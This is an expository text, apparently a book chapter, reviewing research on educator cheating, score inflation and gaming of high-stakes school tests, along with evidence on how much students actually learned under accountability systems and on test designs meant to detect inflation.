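Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They had every pupil's answer to every question on the city's multiple-choice test from 1993 to 2000, and they looked for classrooms that showed two warning signs together.

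One sign was a large gain that vanished. If a teacher has corrected the answer sheets, pupils' scores jump that year, and the next year they gain little or even fall back, because they never learned the material. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's average gain against all others in the same grade and subject, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated:

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

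A class with a rank of 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 0.90 + 0.81, or 1.71. Pupils with an excellent teacher keep most of what they learned, so their class might have ranks of 0.95 and 0.50, which give a score of 1.15. An average class scores 0.50.

The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to change the answers to the same run of questions on many answer sheets, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt predicted how each pupil would answer each question from the pupil's background and from earlier and later scores, then searched each class for the block of matching answers least likely to occur by chance. Five matching correct answers are suspicious if they come from a weak class on the hard final questions, but not if they come from bright pupils on the easy early ones. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were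 across the whole test, whether the similarity was concentrated on certain questions, and whether pupils had missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

Suspicious answers and large score fluctuations can each appear in an honest classroom. Across roughly the three-quarters of classrooms with the least suspicious answers, the two signs were almost unrelated. But large fluctuations suddenly became much more common among classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used the ordinary classrooms to estimate how many of the suspicious ones would have large fluctuations without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. Depending on where they set the thresholds, they found cheating in 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classrooms on any one test, and in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent on at least one of the four reading and mathematics tests.

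This estimate assumes that the relationship would have stayed flat if nobody had cheated, which nobody can observe directly. But the method found no cheating when the researchers shuffled pupils into imaginary classes. When they simulated a teacher who honestly helped half the class answer six more questions correctly, the method flagged cheating only 2 per cent of the time. However, it missed over 40 per cent of simulated cases in which a teacher changed six answers for half the class, so the true rate was probably higher than the estimate.

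The best evidence came from a retest in spring 2002. The city let Jacob and Levitt choose more than 100 classrooms to take another test a few weeks after the official one, under conditions that prevented cheating. In the classrooms they most suspected, reading scores had risen by 28.8 points since the previous year, about twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, those scores fell by 16.2 points. The researchers had also picked out classrooms with large gains but normal answers as well taught. These scored half a point higher in reading on the retest and only 3.3 points lower in mathematics. A randomly chosen group lost 2.3 points.

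Teachers also cheated more where they had more to gain. After Chicago began putting schools on probation and holding pupils back in 1996, cheating rose in low-scoring classrooms but not in high-scoring ones. Teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally. A few extra correct answers could lift these pupils over the national norm used to decide whether a school went on probation. Opportunity also mattered. Third-grade teachers, who could test their own pupils, were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat than teachers who swapped classes.

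Altered answers can make an individual pupil's score nearly worthless, but they had little effect on the city's average. If 5 per cent of classrooms had cheated in reading and each had gained 16 false points, the city's average would have risen by only 0.8 points. However, Jacob and Levitt left out a milder practice that seemed widespread, in which almost every pupil in a class ended the test with a long string of the same letter. With four choices per question and no penalty for guessing, filling in ten blanks this way adds two or three correct answers on average. Some teachers probably filled in the blanks themselves after the test, but others could have told pupils to do it, which many people would consider ordinary test-taking advice.

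### Atlanta

In Atlanta, cheating was common enough to distort the results of a whole district. Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, special investigators appointed by Georgia's governor, found cheating on the 2009 state test in 44 of the 56 schools they examined (*Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*). They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 confessed. Teachers had pointed to correct answers, read them aloud or stressed them with their voices. At some schools, groups of staff met to erase wrong answers and fill in the right ones, and some made transparent answer keys to speed up the work. One child was given a passing score despite sitting under a desk and refusing to take the test.

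The investigation began with an analysis of erasures on answer sheets. The scanners that mark multiple-choice tests can also detect rubbed-out answers, so the testing company counted how often each class's answers had changed from wrong to right. It flagged classes more than three standard deviations above the state average. In 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, more than a fifth of classes were flagged, compared with only 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

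The investigators put the odds of a class being flagged by chance at one in 370. That figure holds only if erasures follow a bell curve, which they may not, and even if it is right, some honest classes will be flagged across a whole state. The investigators did not treat a flag as proof, and they cleared one school where a single class had been flagged. But many Atlanta classes had erasure counts 20 to 50 standard deviations above average, which chance could not explain under any reasonable assumption.

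The sharp fall in flagged classes the following year is even harder to explain innocently. In 2010, newspapers were covering the story and some schools had state monitors. At Parks Middle School, the share of flagged classes fell from 89.5 to 4 per cent. Some principals suggested that pupils had become afraid to erase. In response, the investigators cited a principal who, they concluded, had organized cheating at one school in 2009 and then moved to another that had no monitors. The share of flagged classes fell from 40.7 to 5 per cent at the old school and rose from 3.9 to 19.4 per cent at the new one.

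Most teachers who confessed blamed the district's targets. Every year, each school had to raise the share of pupils who met the state standard and the share who exceeded it. Principals who missed their targets for three years could expect to lose their jobs, and 90 per cent of principals were replaced under the superintendent who introduced the system. Staff at successful schools received bonuses of $50 to $2,000, but the investigators thought these mattered much less than fear of dismissal and public humiliation.

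Each year's target was based on the previous year's results, so staff who cheated one year had to cheat more the next to meet the new target. Suppose 50 per cent of a school's pupils can actually meet the standard, but staff alter enough answers to report 60 per cent. If the next target is 63 per cent and the pupils are no better, staff must inflate the result by 13 percentage points instead of 10. At Parks, the reported share of eighth graders who met the mathematics standard rose from 24 to 86 per cent in one year.

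The false scores also hurt the children who received them. Some could not get special educational help because their scores were too high, and middle-school teachers complained of pupils who arrived with good scores but were several grades behind. Governor Nathan Deal's office also said in *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011) that schools had promoted pupils who had not mastered the material.

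### Generous marking in New York

New York's high-school students take the Regents exams, which are marked out of 100 and include essays and other written answers. For most of the 2000s, students needed 55 in five core subjects for the lowest diploma and 65 for a more prestigious one, and the state phased out the lower standard. Teachers at each student's own school marked the exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) showed that this arrangement led teachers to inflate some students' scores to reach the pass marks.

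Researchers detected teachers inflating scores on New York exams from the distribution of scores. With thousands of students, the number at each score should change smoothly, so about as many should get 64 as 65. *Stanford study reveals why teachers inflated test scores on New York exam* (Andrews, 2016) reports that a student was instead five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Economists call such a pile-up bunching.

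To measure the manipulation, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores that teachers had no reason to change and used it to predict how many students should have had each score near a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and the curve predicts 1,000 students at each score from 60 to 65, but 560 appear at each score from 60 to 64 and 3,200 appear at 65. Then 2,200 students are missing below the pass mark, and there are 2,200 extra students at 65. Teachers have lifted 2,200 of the 5,000 students who should have just failed, or 44 per cent.

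The researchers found the same rate across the core exams from 2004 to 2010. In all, teachers lifted nearly 6 per cent of exams over a pass mark. If they typically added three or four points, the average score rose by only about 0.2 points out of 100, too little to notice in the averages.

State rules required teachers to mark mathematics and science papers a second time if the score was between 60 and 64. But if teachers had only been correcting mistakes, they would have lowered some scores as well as raised others, and the increases would not have stopped at exactly 65. Teachers also seem to have left most 60s alone on the English exam, where one extra essay point usually added four points to the final score, enough to lift a 61 to a pass but not a 60.

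Dee and colleagues think that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing. Pressure on schools was apparently not the motive. Teachers lifted 60 per cent of near misses before the federal and city accountability systems existed, and 42 per cent afterwards. Schools that had missed their federal targets did it no more than schools that had met them, and an experiment that paid staff for better results did not increase it. It was also common on optional exams that students did not need for graduation. The stakes were still high for students, so this is a case of high-stakes testing producing false scores.

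In May 2011, after newspapers exposed the practice, the state banned second markings. The share of near misses that teachers raised to a pass fell from over 60 per cent to between 13 and 17 per cent. The next year, some schools sent their papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. Manipulation essentially disappeared at those schools but continued at the others until they switched too in 2013.

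The researchers estimated how the extra points affected students by comparing those who scored close to 65 before and after these reforms, using students with higher scores to account for other changes over time. The extra points raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 percentage points.

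Retakes explain the second result. After the reforms, most students who narrowly failed retook the exam, and many did considerably better, so they seem to have learned material that a lifted score would have let them skip. Lifting scores hurt students who could have gone on to advanced courses but never acquired the foundations. For students close to dropping out, the diploma was probably worth more than the extra study. The comparison cannot show whether widespread lifting changed how schools taught or how employers valued a diploma.

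Studies elsewhere have also found both benefits and harms. Dee and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which students with inflated grades stayed in education for an extra half-year to a year. They also cite an American study in which students were more likely to drop out of high school if cheating had occurred at their middle school. These results may differ because the scores had different uses. A false pass on a Regents exam counted towards a diploma, whereas a false score in middle school may only hide a child's need for help.

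### Who takes the test

A school can raise its average without changing any scores by leaving its weakest students out of the figures. Suppose that 80 of a school's 100 students average 60 points and the other 20 average 35, so the school's average is 55. If ten of the weaker students are left out, the average rises to 57.2. If 50 students passed and none of the ten did, the pass rate rises from 50 to 56 per cent.

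Schools can keep low scores out of their results by placing more students in special education, where testing rules have often exempted students or left out their scores. In Florida, David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler found that schools became more likely to classify poor and low-scoring students as disabled after the state introduced its testing programme. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback found a moderate amount of similar behaviour in Texas, where schools exempted more students when it would help their rating. Jacob and Levitt cite both studies as evidence of gaming, but some of these students may have had real learning difficulties that schools found by looking harder. The stronger evidence of gaming is that classifications or exemptions changed most where schools had most to gain from them.

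Suspensions around test dates are harder to defend. Figlio found that Florida schools generally punished low-scoring students more severely than high-scoring ones for similar offences, and that the difference grew around the time of the tests, but only in the grades whose scores counted. If a suspension keeps a low-scoring student from taking the tests, the school's average goes up without any student's score being inflated.

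Exclusion can also mislead researchers. If a school leaves weak students out of the state test but not out of an audit test, the gap between the two average scores will look like inflation from teaching to the test. If it leaves them out of both, both averages will rise, and the false gain will look genuine. Researchers can avoid the problem by following the same students over time or checking how many enrolled students have scores.

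### Who gets the attention

When a school's rating depends on its pass rate, the school gains nothing by raising the scores of students who will still fail or who would have passed anyway. In a 2005 study of a Texas elementary school, Jennifer Booher-Jennings described how teachers concentrated on "bubble kids", students just short of passing, at the expense of those they thought had little chance. She called this educational triage. In a presentation of their research, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press report that describes the same practice: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass."

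In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) looked for the effects of triage in Chicago pupils' scores after two reforms, the city's own in 1996 and the No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. After each, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range, but not among the weakest. The evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. The pattern also varied with the difficulty of the pass mark, which suggests that teachers focused on pupils near the pass mark rather than simply on average pupils.

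These gains may be real. If extra lessons help five pupils in a class of 30 improve by 0.3 SD each, those five have learned something. But the class average rises by only 0.05 SD, while the pass rate could rise by as much as 17 percentage points. Anyone who took the pass rate as a sign of general progress would be badly misled, especially the parents of the weakest pupils.

The results for the weakest pupils are compatible with Jacob's finding that Chicago's weakest schools gained most on the city's test, because even a very weak school has some pupils within reach of the pass mark. If teachers concentrated on those pupils, the school's results would improve without any improvement among its lowest achievers.

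### What counts as passing

State officials can raise pass rates without any help from schools if they lower the cut score. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut score is at the average, half of students pass. Lowering the cut score by a quarter of a standard deviation raises the pass rate to 60 per cent, although no student's score has changed.

Several states have recently made such changes. In 2024 Wisconsin set new cut scores and renamed its performance levels, changing "proficient" to "meeting" expectations and "basic" to "approaching" them. Oklahoma lowered its cut scores the same year. In 2025 the Illinois board of education lowered the state's cut scores in English and mathematics, on the grounds that the old ones had labelled many college-ready students as not proficient.

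The Illinois argument may be right, because a cut score is a judgement about how much is enough, and a state can set it too high as easily as too low. But a new cut score breaks the comparison with earlier years, and a reader who sees only that more students are proficient cannot tell whether any students know more. New names for the performance levels make the break more obvious, but they can also soften bad news, since "approaching" sounds more hopeful than "basic".

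Lowering a cut score differs from score inflation because it raises the pass rate without raising scores. The test can still measure students' knowledge as accurately as before, and the state can make the years comparable by publishing average scores or applying the new cut score to the previous year's results. Inflation is harder to correct because it affects the scores themselves. A state with inflated scores could keep the same cut score for a decade and still report progress that had not happened.

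### Was lax security the real cause?

Phelps blames lax security, not high stakes, for Cannell's finding that every state scored above average. Schools often kept the same test for years, and teachers who had seen the questions gave the test to their own pupils. On this view, officials should guard tests better but need not reduce the stakes.

The cheating cases partly support him. Third-grade teachers in Chicago cheated more when they could test their own pupils, Atlanta's suspicious erasures fell sharply once outsiders were watching, and central marking ended the manipulation of the Regents exams without lowering the stakes. Jacob and Levitt say that proper safeguards could greatly reduce the cheating they studied, at fairly low cost. They also found some cheating in Chicago before 1996, when the test's formal stakes were low.

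But weak security cannot fully explain even cheating. It gave teachers the opportunity, but how much they cheated also depended on the pressure that the stakes put on them. In Chicago, cheating rose after 1996 in just those classrooms that the new penalties threatened.

A bigger problem for Phelps is that gains have failed to carry over to other tests even where there was no cheating, or too little to matter. In the 1991 district study, students' performance on the parallel form was evidence against leaked questions being the main cause, and in Chicago cheating explained very little of the gains.

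New York did not reuse questions on its tests for younger pupils, so teachers could not drill pupils on ones they had seen. The state also marked these tests centrally, and Dee and colleagues found no bunching at the cut scores among New York City pupils. Yet most of the eighth-grade gains up to 2009 did not carry over to NAEP. Staff could still have altered answers before sending them off, but nobody has shown that they did so nearly often enough to explain the difference. Predictable questions are a more likely explanation, and keeping the test papers secure does not address that problem.

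Phelps could reply that a predictable test is insecure, because teachers know too much about it in advance. On that definition, he and Koretz agree on much of the mechanism and differ mainly over whether it requires pressure. Cannell's data cannot settle that question, because weak security and pressure from published rankings were both common in the 1980s. Lax security probably explains more of what Cannell found than of the later gains in New York.

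## How much students learned under accountability

A badly inflated score gain can still reflect some real learning. In the 1990s, for example, Texas fourth graders improved on NAEP, though much less than on the state's own test. But a rise in NAEP scores does not show that accountability caused it, because scores also change with family incomes, school spending and the curriculum. To estimate the effect of accountability on learning, researchers need an audit test such as NAEP and a way to estimate what scores would have been without the policy.

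### The states that went first

Researchers disagreed early on about what to compare high-stakes states with. In 2002 Audrey Amrein and David Berliner of Arizona State University studied 18 states that attached serious consequences to their tests. They compared each state's later results on NAEP and college entrance exams with the national trend, and found little sign that the stakes had produced learning that carried over to these other tests. Critics, including the economists Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond, objected that they should have used states that had not raised the stakes as the comparison. The national average includes the high-stakes states, so if many states adopt a policy that works, each of them may do no better than average.

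Another critic, Barak Rosenshine, compared high-stakes states with low-stakes states and found larger NAEP gains in the high-stakes states. Amrein and Berliner replied that high-stakes states had excluded more students from NAEP, which would raise their averages. Those exclusions are a good reason to distrust a simple comparison of averages, but they do not support Amrein and Berliner's original conclusion.

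Hanushek and Raymond (2004), in *Does School Accountability Lead to Improved Student Performance?*, measured growth by comparing a state's eighth graders with its fourth graders four years earlier. For example, if fourth graders averaged 220 in 1996 and eighth graders averaged 272 in 2000, growth was 52 points. This roughly follows the same group of students, so a state does not look successful just because its children start school with advantages. Growth was faster in states where schools could face consequences for bad results, such as a new principal or a state takeover. In states that only published schools' results, the effect was not statistically significant. Publicity may therefore pressure teachers enough to inflate scores without improving teaching much.

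Hispanic students gained most from accountability, while the estimated effect for black students was too small to distinguish from chance. *School Accountability Raises Educational Performance*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the state systems of the 1990s narrowed the gap between Hispanic and white students but not the one between black and white students.

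### The effect of No Child Left Behind

The 2002 law applied to every state at once, so there were no unaffected states to compare against. But about 30 states already had similar systems, so the law changed much less for them. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The impact of No Child Left Behind on student achievement*, used those states to estimate what would have happened in the others without the law.

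They measured how far each group departed from its own earlier trend, because the two groups had been improving at different rates before the law. Suppose the states new to accountability were on course to average 232 in 2007 and reached 242, while the early adopters were on course for 236 and reached 239. The new states beat their trend by 10 points and the early adopters by 3, so the estimated effect of accountability is 7 points. The actual model also allowed for how many years each state had gone without accountability.

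The table gives the estimates from Dee and Jacob's fuller account, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010). Each is the estimated effect of the law by 2007 on a state with no earlier accountability system, compared with a state that had adopted one in 1997. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Grade and subject | Effect in NAEP points | Standard error |
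|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 mathematics | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Grade 4 reading | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Grade 8 reading | −2.1 | 2.1 |

Only the fourth-grade mathematics result is clear. The effect was 0.23 SD, which is enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th and equals about a quarter of the gap between black and white students in 2000. In eighth-grade mathematics, the average effect was 0.10 SD and uncertain, but the share of students reaching NAEP's basic level rose by a statistically significant 5.9 percentage points.

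Fourth graders gained across the whole range of achievement. The effect at the 75th percentile was only three points smaller than at the 10th, so the neglect of the weakest pupils that Neal and Schanzenbach found in Chicago does not seem to have been the national pattern. Hispanic fourth graders gained about 12 points in mathematics, twice as much as white students. The estimated gain for black students is 4.6 points if every state counts equally and 15.4 if states are weighted by enrolment. Either the law worked better in states with many black students, or those few states had something else in common.

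The study found no effect on reading, but it could have missed a modest one. Fourth-grade reading scores fluctuated before 2002, so a straight line fits them poorly. For eighth-grade reading, NAEP had only two results from before 2002 from which to estimate a trend.

Scores in the states that were new to accountability might have risen for other reasons, such as a faster recovery from the 2001 recession. Dee and Jacob checked for this by applying the same model to poverty, income, employment and public-school enrolment, none of which should have responded to a testing law. Of the 40 estimates, one was significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about two.

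International tests show a similar pattern. Between 2003 and 2007, American fourth graders gained 11 points on an international mathematics test, compared with 4 points in other rich countries, while their scores on an international reading test changed about as much as those of other countries. A comparison with Catholic schools, to which the law hardly applied, also suggests gains in mathematics. But the Catholic Church's sexual abuse scandal was driving families away from those schools at the time, which may have changed the mix of pupils.

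Under the law, school districts new to accountability spent about $570 more per pupil, an increase of nearly 7 per cent that extra federal money did not match. Some of the mathematics gain may have come from this spending rather than from the threat of sanctions. Teachers also moved time from science and social studies to the tested subjects, particularly reading, which makes the lack of a clear gain in reading more puzzling. The National Research Council notes that NAEP science scores did not change significantly, despite the lost lesson time.

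### The average effect

In its 2011 review, the National Research Council excluded studies without a proper comparison group and, where it could, relied on tests without stakes. Its preferred estimate for systems like No Child Left Behind was 0.08 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. A collection of 14 studies, mostly of the state systems of the 1990s, and the average of Dee and Jacob's four results both gave this number. In the 14 studies, 66 of 76 estimates were positive.

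That second average, 0.08 SD, combines 0.17 SD in mathematics with zero in reading, so it describes neither subject. It is small compared with the policy's ambitions, since the highest-scoring countries were often a full SD ahead of the United States. But it is respectable by the ordinary standards of school reform. An experiment with smaller classes in Tennessee produced gains of 0.15 to 0.25 SD, and the gains were much smaller when states tried to reduce class sizes everywhere.

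Exit exams, which students had to pass to graduate, had worse results. A study of NAEP results from 1971 to 2004 found that their average effect on achievement was zero, and another found that the harder exams lowered graduation rates by about two percentage points.

The NAEP estimate of 0.08 SD may slightly overstate how much students learned across whole subjects. If teachers concentrate on the parts of a subject that are easy to test, scores can rise on any test that favours those parts, as NAEP may.

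### Two trials of teacher bonuses

Randomized trials don't require comparable states, because they assign the incentive to schools at random. Two large trials of teacher bonuses, in Kenya and India, seem to support opposite conclusions.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 rural primary schools in Kenya that the education ministry considered in need of help. For two years, 50 of the schools, chosen at random, competed for prizes based on their pupils' district exam results. Teachers at winning schools received goods such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. To discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away, the charity running the programme gave absent pupils very low marks. It also set its own exams, which did not affect the prizes.

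By the second year, schools in the programme were 0.22 SD ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. About two-thirds of this lead came from persuading more enrolled pupils to sit the exams. In most subjects the formula gave an absent pupil 15 out of 100, while a pupil who guessed every answer could expect about 25, so a teacher could gain about ten points by getting a pupil who knew nothing to sit the exam.

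Pupils in the programme also scored 0.14 SD higher on the district exams, but about the same as other pupils on the charity's exams, which by then consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions. On the charity's English test, they improved more on multiple-choice questions, the format of nearly all the district exams. The programme did not reduce teachers' absences, which stood at about 20 per cent, or lead teachers to set more homework, but schools held more exam-preparation sessions.

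These results fit score inflation well, but the trial was too small to prove it. The estimated effect on the charity's exams was −0.02 SD, with a margin of error from about −0.14 to +0.11, so a modest real gain is possible. The difference between the effects on the two kinds of exam was not statistically significant either. A year after the prizes stopped, the lead on the prize formula had disappeared. The lead on the district exams had shrunk to 0.08 SD, but so many pupils had left by then that Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out that the remaining pupils had kept all their gains.

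The Indian trial took place in Andhra Pradesh, in government primary schools that typically had three teachers. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) compared 100 schools where teachers could earn bonuses for their own pupils' progress, 100 where bonuses depended on the whole school's progress, and 100 with no bonuses. The researchers drew the schools at random, in proportion to enrolment, so the results describe ordinary rural schools better than the Kenyan results do.

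Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point by which their pupils' average scores in mathematics and language rose. In the first year, the first five points earned nothing, so a teacher whose class improved by 12 points received 3,500 rupees, when a month's salary was about 8,000. Bonuses averaged around 3 per cent of annual pay. Because every pupil's progress counted towards the average, teachers had no reason to concentrate on children near a pass mark.

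After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 SD in mathematics and 0.17 SD in language. They were also ahead in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus, by about 0.14 SD on average over the two years. About 30 per cent of the questions in the rewarded subjects were "conceptual", testing familiar skills in ways that the textbook did not, and pupils gained on these as well. Teachers were absent about as often as before, but they reported more homework, classwork and test preparation, and extra teaching time.

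The two trials found similar gains on the tests that earned the bonus. In Indian schools where the bonus depended on the whole school's progress, as it did in Kenya, pupils gained 0.15 SD by the second year. Kenyan pupils gained 0.14 SD. The trials disagree on whether the learning was broader, but they tested for this differently. The Kenyan researchers used a separate exam in the same subjects. In India, the conceptual questions were part of the test that earned the bonus, and the unrewarded tests were in other subjects. The National Research Council therefore warned that India's mathematics and language gains might be inflated. Glewwe and colleagues add that general exam technique could have helped Indian pupils with unfamiliar questions and even in other subjects.

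Exam technique is unlikely to explain all of it, though. Fewer than half the questions in mathematics and language were multiple choice, so teachers had less to gain from teaching pupils to guess. Outside invigilators supervised the tests, and few questions were repeated. Indian teachers therefore had fewer ways than Kenyan teachers to earn a bonus without teaching the subject.

Who received the reward probably mattered too. By the second year, Indian schools that paid teachers for their own pupils' progress had gained 0.28 SD, nearly twice as much as those with a shared bonus. Teachers can leave the work to their colleagues when everyone shares a prize, and this is easier in a Kenyan school with 12 teachers than in an Indian one with three. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) found that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual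 bonuses finished 0.54 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.35 SD ahead in language. The Kenyan teachers, by contrast, knew their programme was temporary, so they had little reason to put effort into learning whose benefits would come later.

Rewards based on Kenya's exams could still lead to real learning. In a second trial in the same area, also covered by the National Research Council, the charity rewarded pupils instead of teachers. It paid school costs for the sixth-grade girls with the best district exam results. In the district where the programme ran smoothly, girls in the first group were still 0.24 SD ahead on the district exams a year later, and 0.19 SD ahead on a test without stakes. Teachers also came to school more often. Perhaps the girls had more use for real knowledge than teachers working for a prize such as a tea set, because the girls hoped to stay in school for years.

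Bonuses have also worked in Rwanda. *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (2020) reports that paying teachers according to how their pupils ranked against similar pupils raised learning by 0.16 SD within the second year, or 0.20 SD including the effect on who applied to teach. American results have been less encouraging. In Nashville, 296 mathematics teachers volunteered for a three-year trial with bonuses of $5,000 to $15,000, and their pupils gained a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD even on the test that determined the bonus. Incentives may have more room to increase effort where a quarter of teachers are absent on a typical day.

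### College and earnings in Texas

Later earnings are a useful check because schools can't coach students for them. In a 2016 study, David Deming and three colleagues followed students who had entered Texas high schools in the second half of the 1990s. The state was raising the pass rate required for an acceptable rating by five percentage points a year, so a school could be safe one year and at risk of missing that rating the next without having changed. The researchers compared year groups within the same school that had faced different levels of this risk.

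When a school risked the lowest rating, its students did better on the state's tenth-grade mathematics exam. They were also more likely to attend a four-year college and complete a degree, and at age 25 they earned about 1 per cent more. So pressure on the weakest schools did some lasting good, even though the state's test scores were considerably inflated.

Schools that were close to earning a better-than-acceptable rating responded differently, by placing more low-scoring students in special education, which kept those students' scores out of the rating. Reclassifying a few students could be enough to lift such a school to the higher rating, while a school far below the threshold had too many failing students for this to work. Students at the schools close to a higher rating showed no overall benefit, and the low scorers among them were later less likely to have a degree and earned less.

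Degrees and earnings depend on more than learning. Texas students had to pass the exam to graduate, so coaching could have helped some of them get a diploma, which could have raised their pay. Coaching would not easily explain why more of them completed four-year degrees. The study also compares schools under more and less pressure within one system, so it cannot show whether Texas students as a whole were better off than they would have been without accountability.

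### The decline since 2013

American scores stopped rising around the time accountability began to weaken. From 2012 the federal government excused most states from parts of the 2002 law, and in 2015 Congress replaced it. Between 2013 and 2019 the NAEP average fell from 268 to 263 in eighth-grade reading and from 285 to 282 in eighth-grade mathematics. By 2024, after the pandemic, the averages were 258 in reading and 274 in mathematics.

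Those who blame weaker accountability point to this timing and to the fact that scores fell most among the lowest achievers, whom the old law had pressed schools to help. Their explanation is plausible given Ho and Polikoff's 2025 review, which concluded that accountability tends to help the weakest schools most.

But scores did not fall most where the law had raised them most. Dee and Jacob found its largest effect in fourth-grade mathematics, where the average fell only one point between 2013 and 2019. They found no clear effect on reading, yet the eighth-grade reading average fell five points. Removing a policy does not necessarily reverse its effects, since teachers may keep good habits after the pressure has gone. Even so, weaker accountability seems a poor explanation for the fall in reading.

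Something outside schools may also have contributed. In a 2025 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Nat Malkus pointed out that American adults had also lost ground on an international test of literacy and numeracy, again with the largest losses among the lowest scorers. School ratings cannot have affected people who left school decades ago. Smartphones spread over the same years and could have affected both groups, but the timing is no better evidence for blaming phones than for blaming Congress.

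A study like Dee and Jacob's would help settle the matter, but more than 40 states received exemptions within a few years of each other, leaving few for comparison. State tests are not a good substitute for NAEP here, because the gap that reardon and colleagues found between the two would tend to make the decline look smaller than it was. Weaker accountability may well have contributed to the losses in mathematics, especially among weak students, but nobody has shown how much.

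### Mississippi and the limits of NAEP

Mississippi went against the national trend. Its fourth graders' average NAEP reading score rose from 209 in 2013 to 219 in 2019. The average was 219 again in 2024, by which time the state had overtaken the national average. A 2013 law introduced reading coaches, teacher training and early screening for reading problems. It also required third graders who failed a state reading test to repeat the year, with some exemptions.

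Critics, including the statistician Howard Wainer, argue that this last rule produced much of the gain. NAEP tests fourth graders, so holding back the weakest third graders keeps them out of the tested grade. This can raise the average even if no teacher prepares students for NAEP.

The size of the effect depends on how those children score when they reach fourth grade a year late. Suppose that 90 of 100 pupils would average 215 and the other ten 165, for an overall average of 210. If schools hold back the ten, fourth grade averages 215 that year. The next year, the ten take the test with 90 newly promoted pupils who also average 215. If the extra year has raised the ten's average to 185, the overall average is 212. Most of the false gain disappears after one year, unless schools keep increasing the number of pupils they hold back.

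The dates also count against the critics' explanation. Schools first held pupils back under the law at the end of the 2014–15 school year, so those pupils were missing from fourth grade in 2015–16, when there was no NAEP reading test. The state's average had already risen five points, to 214, on the early 2015 test, before the rule had kept anyone out of fourth grade.

The remaining two-point gain in the example comes from giving ten children an extra year of school. They read better than they would have a year earlier, but they are now being compared with children in other states who have not had the extra year. Kirsten Slungaard Mumma and Marcus Winters compared Mississippi pupils who had just failed the third-grade test with those who had just passed. The pupils who repeated the year did considerably better in English by sixth grade, but they were also a year older when they reached it.

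Eighth-grade results suggest that the early gains have not led to equally large gains later. Mississippi's eighth graders averaged 253 in reading in both 2013 and 2024, while the national average fell by about nine points, so the state gained about nine points relative to the nation. Researchers could better separate the effect of better teaching from that of an extra year of school by comparing children of the same age, regardless of grade.

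## Test designs meant to resist inflation

Many researchers would rather repair high-stakes tests than abolish them, because accountability seems to have produced some real learning. Some proposals make tests less predictable or measure the inflation that predictability allows. Others ease the pressure on schools or make cheating harder. Most have had few trials, and some have had none.

### Audit questions inside the test

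In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) propose putting the audit inside the high-stakes test. Most of the test would stay the same, but it would include a few audit questions that cover the same domain without the patterns teachers have learned to expect. If students do much worse on these than on the routine questions, their scores may be inflated. A state could run such an audit in any grade and year, whereas NAEP covers only three grades and skips some years. Students would also try equally hard on both kinds of question, because they would not know which was which.

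To write audit questions, test-makers first have to decide what conclusion the scores should support. They then compare several years' tests to look for patterns, using commercial preparation books, which often point them out. Omissions are harder to spot than repeated questions, because test-makers have to keep the whole subject in mind to notice what is missing.

Some audit questions test content that the routine questions leave out, to detect reallocation. Others test familiar content in an unfamiliar style, to detect coaching. Suppose a state's questions on Pythagoras's theorem always use triangles whose sides are multiples of 3, 4 and 5. An audit question could allow a calculator and give the two shorter sides as 5 and 7, which makes the longest side the square root of 74, or about 8.6. Students who have only memorized the 3-4-5 pattern will get the routine questions right but this one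 wrong.

In practice, an audit question may also be harder for reasons unrelated to coaching. The simplest solution is to include audit questions in the test's first year, before teachers have adapted to it, and see how the gap changes. Test-makers can do this with item response theory. In one common version, the chance that a student answers a question correctly is:

P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

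Here θ is the student's proficiency, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and c is the chance of a lucky guess. If students learn more of the subject, θ rises and they do better on every question. If teachers coach them, the routine questions seem to become easier while the audit questions stay as hard as before.

Consider a simple example with no guessing and a = 1. In the first year, a routine question and an audit question both have a difficulty of 0, and a typical student, with a proficiency of 0, has a 50 per cent chance of answering each correctly. Two years later, a typical student has a 69 per cent chance on the routine question but 55 per cent on the audit question. This implies that proficiency has risen by 0.8 if measured by the routine question but 0.2 if measured by the audit question, so three-quarters of the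 apparent gain is inflation.

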